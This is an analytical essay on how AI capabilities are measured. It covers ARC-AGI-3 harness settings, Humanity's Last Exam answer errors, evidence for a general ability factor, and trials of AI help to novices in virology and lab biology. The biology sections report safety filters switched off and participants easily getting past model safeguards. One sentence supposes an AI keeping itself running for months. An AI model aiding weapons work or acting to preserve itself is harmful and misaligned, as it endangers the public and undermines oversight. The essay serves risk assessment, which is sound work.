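OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out each game again at every move.

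In September, ARC Prize began publishing two sets of scores. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The table compares Standard scores with the best score published for each model.

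| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

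With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning effort setting made little difference to the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's figures for the Standard harness show Astra scoring 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. This may also be because the Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning. At low effort, the model may leave its best ideas in that reasoning, while at no effort it has to put them in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

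ARC Prize used a strict setup because when a harness helps only with games its builders knew, the score reflects the builders' intelligence. The foundation also believes that a truly general AI should not need special help with a new task. When OpenAI published its results, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings available to every customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but he thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

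Both kinds of score are useful for comparing companies, but the higher one matters more for judging danger. A criminal using an AI model, or a company using one for research, has no reason to delete its reasoning after every step. The official 7.8% accurately measured Sol's performance under the official rules, but it was a poor guide to what Sol could do for users who kept its reasoning.

The harness explains only part of the rise in scores. TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, including its own, because the two scores come from different setups. But even under the Standard harness, the least favorable measure for OpenAI's model, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, a large improvement for two months.

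Frieder's contest entry used ordinary files instead of a company's built-in memory features, recording the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. With one graphics card and nine hours, it scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. According to Faisal, the contest winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private one. Anyone with the right software can therefore supply much of the missing memory from outside, and such substitutes weaken claims that a particular skill is necessary.

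### How models failed, and how Astra played

On 1 May 2026, before OpenAI's findings about the harness, ARC Prize published its analysis of 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had both scored under 0.5%. ARC Prize used AI tools to compare each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person then checked the findings. It found three patterns.

In the most common kind of failure, a model noticed what an action did but never worked out what that meant for the game as a whole. Opus 4.7 failed at the game cd82 in this way.

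Models also mistook the games for others in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. From a slight visual resemblance, a model inferred a complete set of false rules, then used its moves to test things the game did not contain.

Early success can also be a poor sign of understanding. In a game called ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions. It was working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character, but the mistake didn't matter on that level. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus treated its first win as confirmation of the theory, built a new plan on it, and never recovered.

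Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but kept switching between them. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described how an object's movements were mirrored, but then compared the game to four others instead of using what it had found.

ARC Prize presented these patterns as limits on the models' ability to learn. OpenAI's later work makes that less certain. A model whose reasoning is deleted after every move would also notice facts without combining them and keep returning to ideas it had already considered. But OpenAI studied Sol, not GPT-5.5, and forgetting does not explain why a model would mistake ls20 for Breakout. Some of the failures were probably real weaknesses in the models. The replays cannot show how many, because nobody reran the same model with its earlier reasoning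 kept.

Astra's replays from four months later look very different. Astra wrote itself short, precise notes in a notation it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. In an advanced setup that let it run programs, it built its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

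With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

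Astra was efficient only in the number of actions it took. Its 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus a small bonus for each one they completed. But a few hundred dollars per unfamiliar problem would deter few governments, companies or criminal groups.

Models that did well on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle have also not always done well on another. In ARC Prize's late-2026 results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The gap could come from heavy practice on coloured grids, or from a real difference between inferring a rule from examples and discovering one by acting. Either way, a single puzzle score is weak evidence about how a model would handle an unfamiliar situation in a computer network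 or a laboratory.

### The exam's scores and its wrong answers

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also started low and rose quickly. When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o answered about 3% of the questions correctly and the best model about 8%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported about 40% for Opus 4.6 working from memory, and about 53% when it could search the web and run code. A month later, the same model topped the ARC-AGI-3 table with 0.50%.

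Without tools, HLE tests what a model knows and can work out. With tools, it also tests how well the model can find information, and the model may find the exam's own questions and answers online. For most threats the score with tools is more relevant, since a person who asks an AI for help usually has an internet connection. But it is a weaker measure of uplift, because the same person could have searched the web without the AI.

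Some of the exam's official answers are wrong. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, estimated that published research directly contradicts about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent to search the scientific literature for evidence about each answer, then had human experts assess a sample.

One of the questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that these atoms are hardly part of the Earth's matter, and that oganesson is probably neither a gas nor chemically noble. It blamed the way the organisers collected questions. Writers earned money for questions that AI models got wrong, and models were very likely to be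 marked wrong when the official answer was false. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The organisers later had experts review the same kind of question and found a lower rate of disagreement with the official answers, about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They estimated a rate of about 15% for the public questions as a whole. If that is right, a perfect expert would score only about 85%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have learned the exam's wrong answers.

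The errors matter most for biological weapons, because the audit found so many doubtful answers in biology and chemistry. A model's score on those questions could understate its useful knowledge, since the model loses marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. The score could also overstate what the model can do, because, as the organisers accept, answering closed questions well is not the same as carrying out research.

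### Why there will be another unsolved test

ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, targets what its organisers call the "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones, according to Faisal. The organisers say AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They cite a proof by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They think this work draws on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

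The foundation builds each version around what current AI cannot do. It says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls a moving target, and it replaces a test when AI closes the gap. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Until then, some version of ARC-AGI will probably be unsolved at almost any time.

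AI models have reached high scores sooner on each new version of ARC-AGI. o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 came more than five years after the test's release. Opus 5 reached 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months after its release, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 after about six months. If the best models score close to zero on ARC-AGI-4 when it appears, that will show that its designers found something AI still does badly, but the models will keep all the abilities they already had.

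## Whether different AI abilities rise together

A model's failure at a puzzle test is evidence about its skill at biology or hacking only if those abilities tend to go together. On one common view, a single general ability underlies nearly every test score, so a model that fails a hard puzzle test is probably weak at other hard things too. On another common view, each model has a jagged profile, far above people at some tasks and far below them at others that look no harder, so a puzzle score is a poor guide to its other abilities.

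Each picture has good evidence behind it, and both can be true of the same models.

### Jagged profiles

The description "jagged" comes from an experiment on office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some working without AI and some with OpenAI's GPT-4. On product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The researchers also set a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews and was designed to defeat GPT-4. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 60% and 71% in the two groups that used GPT-4.

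The experiment couldn't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers had set out to find one. It also measured people working with a model, and some of them may have answered wrongly because they trusted GPT-4 too much. But later models have been just as uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved an open problem in mathematics but failed at simple games in official testing.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure an AI's full range of abilities. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results, and made each worth ten points.

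| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten abilities improved between the two models, and the other three did not. On-the-spot reasoning, the ability closest to abstraction on novel puzzles, improved most.

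The total depends heavily on how one combines the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a family of averages that penalise imbalance to different degrees. One of these is the geometric mean, which is zero if any single score is zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57%.

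Neither total helps much in judging a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left specialist know-how out of their definition, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also excludes autonomous agency. A score of zero for storing memories would matter a great deal for an AI trying to keep itself running for months, but hardly at all for one answering a biologist's questions for an hour. Even the first AI might make up for this by keeping notes in ordinary files, as Frieder's contest entry did in ARC-AGI-3. The published scores also cover models only up to GPT-5, and newer models may have different gaps.

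### Finding a general factor

The idea of a single general ability comes from the study of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores.

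Researchers look for the same thing in AI by treating each model as a test-taker. The table below shows four invented models.

| Model | Chemistry | Programming | Puzzles | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 10% | −2.4 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| D | 80% | 90% | 70% | +2.4 |

The first step puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The second finds the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The weights are nearly equal, at 0.57 each for chemistry and puzzles and 0.60 for programming. The weighted totals, which statisticians call the first principal component, are the general scores in the last column. They account for 93% of the variation in the table.

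The puzzle test adds more than that figure might suggest. B and C have the same general score, but C is better at chemistry and worse at puzzles. Someone who compared them only by their puzzle scores would wrongly expect B to be the better chemist. The general factor captures the large gap between A and D, while the jaggedness shows up in comparisons between models of similar overall strength.

Real data also contain a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten tests and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Other studies disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one that found a single factor explaining 65.6% of the variance, and another that found separate factors for comprehension,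 language modelling and reasoning. The number of factors a study finds depends partly on which models and tests it includes.

### Epoch AI's index and "Claudiness"

The research group Epoch AI publishes a general score for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 150. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI uses the models that took several to work out how hard each test is compared with the others. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, the index assumes that:

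**Expected test score = S(slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty))**

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A test is most informative about models whose capability is close to its difficulty, and the slope determines how wide that range is.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and an invented slope of 0.2. A model with 110 points should score 0.03%, and a model with 120 points 0.25%. The test would barely distinguish the two, since both score under 1%. Yet when the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By that rule, the stronger model could handle tasks about four times as long.

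In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for further dimensions in its data. The first component explained about half the variance. The second was far smaller, and only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It separated models that were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

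Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

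If AI abilities all depend on a shared general ability, failing a hard puzzle test would suggest that a model is weak in general. But abilities may instead arrive when somebody pays to develop them, in which case a model could gain one without being able to solve puzzles. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may score poorly on its index of general capability and still be very capable in its own field.

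### How much of the factor is the calendar

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between two tests' rankings of AI models is 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that whichever of two models scores higher on one test will also score higher on the other about three times in four. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes these figures up. Almost any two tests will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019.

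In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models with complete results on five tests, the general factor explained 90% of the variance in scores. Krakauer then tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each test's scores by release date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. The factor still explained 77% of the variance in these distances. A model that scores above the trend for its release date on one test therefore usually does so on others, so release date does not fully explain why scores rise together. However, release date is only a rough stand-in for resources, because two models released in the same month may have had very different training budgets.

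The factor may also be getting weaker. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer also reports that most pairs of tests correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, with an average correlation of −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation beneath the factor. But subtracting each model's overall level would produce nearly the same average by arithmetic alone. A model that scores above its own overall level on some tests must score below it on others, which with five tests gives an average correlation of about −0.25. Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still rose together, as did those on school arithmetic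 and programming, and these exceptions are more informative than the average.

### Where the puzzles and the exam fit

No published study appears to have correlated many models' scores on ARC-AGI or HLE with their scores on tests of biological weapons assistance, cyber offence or automated AI research. The existing evidence is indirect.

Of the ten tests Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed, HLE had the weakest correlation with the general factor, at 0.768. Squaring this shows that the factor accounts for about 59% of the variation in HLE scores, compared with 89% for GPQA Diamond, another test of difficult science questions, and 85% for SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research. HLE is therefore a fair but imprecise guide to general capability, perhaps partly because some of its official answers are wrong.

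ARC-AGI-2 may be further from the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues compared six models' scores on it with their scores on Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which the taker completes a pattern of shapes. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87, but scores on the matrices were almost unrelated to the average of 11 general tests, with a correlation of 0.09. Six models is a very small sample, and the 0.87 depends heavily on one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as any of the others.

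Vision may set such tests apart as much as reasoning does. In another task, a player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already found empty. On the hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also received a text description that added no new information. Most of the work in the four threats can be done with text, so a weakness in reading pictures would offer little protection against them.

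*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, comes closest to the missing comparison. It estimates four separate abilities, or axes, from the scores of models and people. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fall on an axis that the researchers call fluid intelligence, and agentic tests, in which a model carries out long tasks, fall on another. The biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, fall on a third axis with other science tests. At the end of August 2026, the best models were probably above every human group on the science axis, but still below human experts on the fluid intelligence axis. On WMDP's biology questions, the best model scored 87.5% and human experts 60.5%.

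This suggests that AI can gain hazardous knowledge before it matches experts at puzzles, but the separation between the axes is uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the researchers had to add assumptions before repeated runs agreed on the same four axes. Including people also increases the separation, because ordinary people find ARC puzzles easy and expert science questions nearly impossible. The two abilities could be more closely related among AI models alone. WMDP also tests broad recall, which is only a small part of what an attacker would need.

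*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, goes further and calls broad knowledge and fluid reasoning "orthogonal", or unrelated. It cites language models that scored above 90% on many knowledge tests and below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. But that gap does not show that the two abilities are uncorrelated. If a school class averages 90% in spelling and 20% in algebra, the same pupils can still be at the top in both. The best models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as well.

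When every model fails a test, the scores vary too little to reveal almost any correlation with other abilities. The ADeLe Team, researchers who developed a different way to evaluate AI, notes that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that nearly all models share or nearly all lack. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored close to zero. The test looked most like evidence of safety then, but those scores could not show whether models that were better at the games were also better at hacking.

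### Why correlation cannot show need

If puzzle skill and hacking skill each correlate at 0.8 with general capability and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. That is close to the 0.68 that Epoch AI found between tests in different categories. The two skills should therefore correlate substantially even if hacking requires no puzzle skill, because more computing power and better training raise both.

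It is also hard to guess which abilities will rise with general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety tests, found that researchers could not easily predict which tests would be unrelated to general capability, and recommended measuring the correlation for every new test. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models and found a looser link for creativity, whose correlation with general capability was about 0.53, leaving more than 70% of the variation in creativity unexplained. If performance on ARC-AGI-4, whose tasks call for new ideas, is also loosely linked to general capability, failing it will be weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than failing an ordinary hard test.

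The Policy Lab's researchers tried two formulas for how abilities combine. In the one they adopted, a test score depends on a weighted sum of abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. In the other, every ability a task draws on is necessary, so the chances of handling each part multiply. An AI model with a 90% chance of handling the knowledge in a task and a 10% chance of handling the abstraction would succeed only 9% of the time, and perfect knowledge would raise that only to 10%. When the researchers tried to fit this second formula to their data, the estimates did not converge. The data are too sparse for that failure to count as evidence that strong abilities make up for weak ones.

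### Rating what each task demands

A more direct way to study which abilities a task needs is to examine the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates each test question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Five of the scales cover areas of knowledge, two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, and the rest cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and learning and abstraction. A language model assigns the ratings using written criteria for each level, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

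For example, in a well-known psychology question, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The 0 means that answering it requires no quantitative reasoning, which correlations between test scores could not establish.

Zhou and colleagues rated how much of each ability 16,108 questions from 63 tasks demand, then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's level in an ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands level 4 in an ability and the model has only level 2, the model will probably fail, and the researchers can see from its profile of levels which ability it lacks. They can also ask whether it would succeed with more of that ability.

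The predictions are fairly good. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version that *Nature* published in 2026, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. On the ADeLe Team's own chart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions for GPT-4o scored 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks.

The profiles are also evidence that abilities can rise separately. Knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model, while reasoning, learning and abstraction improved most in models trained to reason at length. A developer could therefore build a large model with much specialist knowledge but little skill at unfamiliar puzzles. But some apparent unevenness between abilities only reflects differences in test difficulty. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

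Someone could rate each step of a threat model in the same way, including how much learning and abstraction it demands. The published ratings cover text questions from existing tests, which are much shorter than a break-in or a research project. Each rating applies to a particular way of doing the task, and a suitable tool or memorised solution can remove the need for abstraction. The scale for unusual questions helps detect memorised answers, but it cannot account for every tool.

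### An experiment that could show need

Researchers would learn most from comparing models like B and C in the invented table, which have equal general capability but unequal puzzle skill. If hacking requires puzzle skill, B, the better puzzle solver, should be better at hacking. They would need many such pairs, because models that differ in puzzle skill usually differ in other ways too. For instance, C knows more chemistry than B.

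Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by training two copies of a model whose weights anyone can download, one on a wide range of unfamiliar puzzles and the other on the same amount of ordinary training data. They would then give both copies the same hacking tests in a closed environment. If the puzzle-trained copy did better, puzzle skill probably helps with hacking, although the result would not prove that hacking requires it.

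If the copies did equally well at hacking, the training might have taught only the kind of puzzle it used. Researchers could check this by testing both copies on a different kind. For example, if the training used coloured grids, the test could use games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If the trained copy improved at the games but not at hacking, that would be good evidence that novel-puzzle abstraction had not been limiting its hacking.

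## Trials of AI help with biology

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is an expert-written exam about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker has to select all the true ones and no false ones. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. Public AI systems were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-2 at the time.

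The marking is strict, so someone guessing on a question with six statements would get full marks one time in 64. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that virologists averaged about 22%, even with 15 to 30 minutes a question and access to anything except AI or their colleagues. That score can still reflect fairly accurate judgment of individual statements, since someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78% of the time would get all six right only about 22% of the time.

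Models have improved a good deal since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model, which by the same arithmetic means it judged about 92% of statements correctly. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation whose researchers helped write the test. The model scored about the same on a revised version that makes shortcuts harder, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain its score.

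Test-takers must explain why an experiment failed by weighing several plausible causes against the evidence. This requires working knowledge that experienced people share but seldom write down, whereas HLE's hummingbird question requires a single fact that almost nobody knows.

Public assessments of the biological threat describe four broad kinds of skill, and HLE touches only part of one.

| Skill | What it involves | Does HLE test it? |
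|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining knowledge | Locating reliable information and fitting it together | Partly, through specialist facts |
| Planning | Choosing an approach and suitable materials | No |
| Troubleshooting | Working out why something failed and what to change | Hardly at all |
| Hands-on work | Careful technique, and judging by eye whether work is going well | No |

Developers' hazard tests concentrate on the first three. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in biology, lists tests of laboratory procedure, troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge. METR notes that companies could once use such tests to help rule out risk, because models did worse than experts. Models now do better than experts on most of them, so the scores no longer help rule out risk. The scores also don't measure how much a person would gain from using a model, so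 researchers began running trials with people.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, gave people without biology training difficult questions to answer on a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, each typically did one longer computing task, either with AI or with only the internet. Those with AI could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

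Novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and just over 17% with it, about three and a half times as many. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the percentages.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31%. Experts still outscored novices with AI in molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. The best model scored 49.2% there on its own, so the novices missed much of the help the models could have given them.

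The gain is less surprising than its size suggests, because participants could do well on most of these tasks by copying the model's answer. The trial therefore mainly measures how good the models' answers were and how often people accepted them. The written part also had only ten participants, who knew when they had AI.

AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, a long virology design exercise in which novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If they are right, much of AI's help on the other tasks came from giving novices the right information when they needed it. The evidence for this is weak, however, because participants received incomplete instructions by mistake and the models sometimes refused to help.

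Such refusals were a minor obstacle overall. About 90% of participants who had AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

Trials in a physical laboratory are rare, but they are a harder test of uplift because a chatbot can't do a novice's practical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They all attempted the same harmless three-day task, five with OpenAI's o1 and the internet and five with the internet alone.

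Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had finished. The paper reports three in the other group, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the successes were not all due to the AI or the internet.

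The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice fails in the lab. The team had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. That problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that its answers were so long and detailed that they slowed the work down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The models came from Anthropic,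 Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

The tasks stood in for the kinds of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find out how to reach each goal, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work by hand. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

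The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but there could still be a moderate one.

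Several other measures favoured AI. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group in 21 of them. On one core task, which people traditionally learn from a mentor because it needs clean technique and a trained eye, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

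After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the trial gives some confidence that AI had no large effect, with signs of modest help.

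### What forecasters had expected

Most specialists had expected AI to help far more than it did. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in many fields.

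| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The groups are small, so their order could be partly due to chance. But the typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, at a time when models were already outscoring virologists on written tests.

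The same people estimated the risk that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

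### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

One explanation for the small effect is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. On this view, better models would change little, because a chatbot can't give people manual skill. Some findings from the Active Site trial fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the task that people usually learn from a mentor. Over the eight weeks, AI users also came to see AI as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

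Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed this in a core task where participants had to work out at a computer which of the supplied materials would fit together before doing anything by hand. The models often got this wrong, but the researchers found that most people in the AI group still asked for the right materials. Only 12 then finished the task, which suggested that the main problem was a lack of manual skill.

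Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, lowered that count. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered anything, the original analysis had counted 56 as making the right choice. But many people had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 had used the right materials in their final attempt, and only 29 of those had also used a suitable method.

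Of the 29 people who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). The success rate among all 56 people was 21%. Bad advice had stopped many of them before their manual skill was tested.

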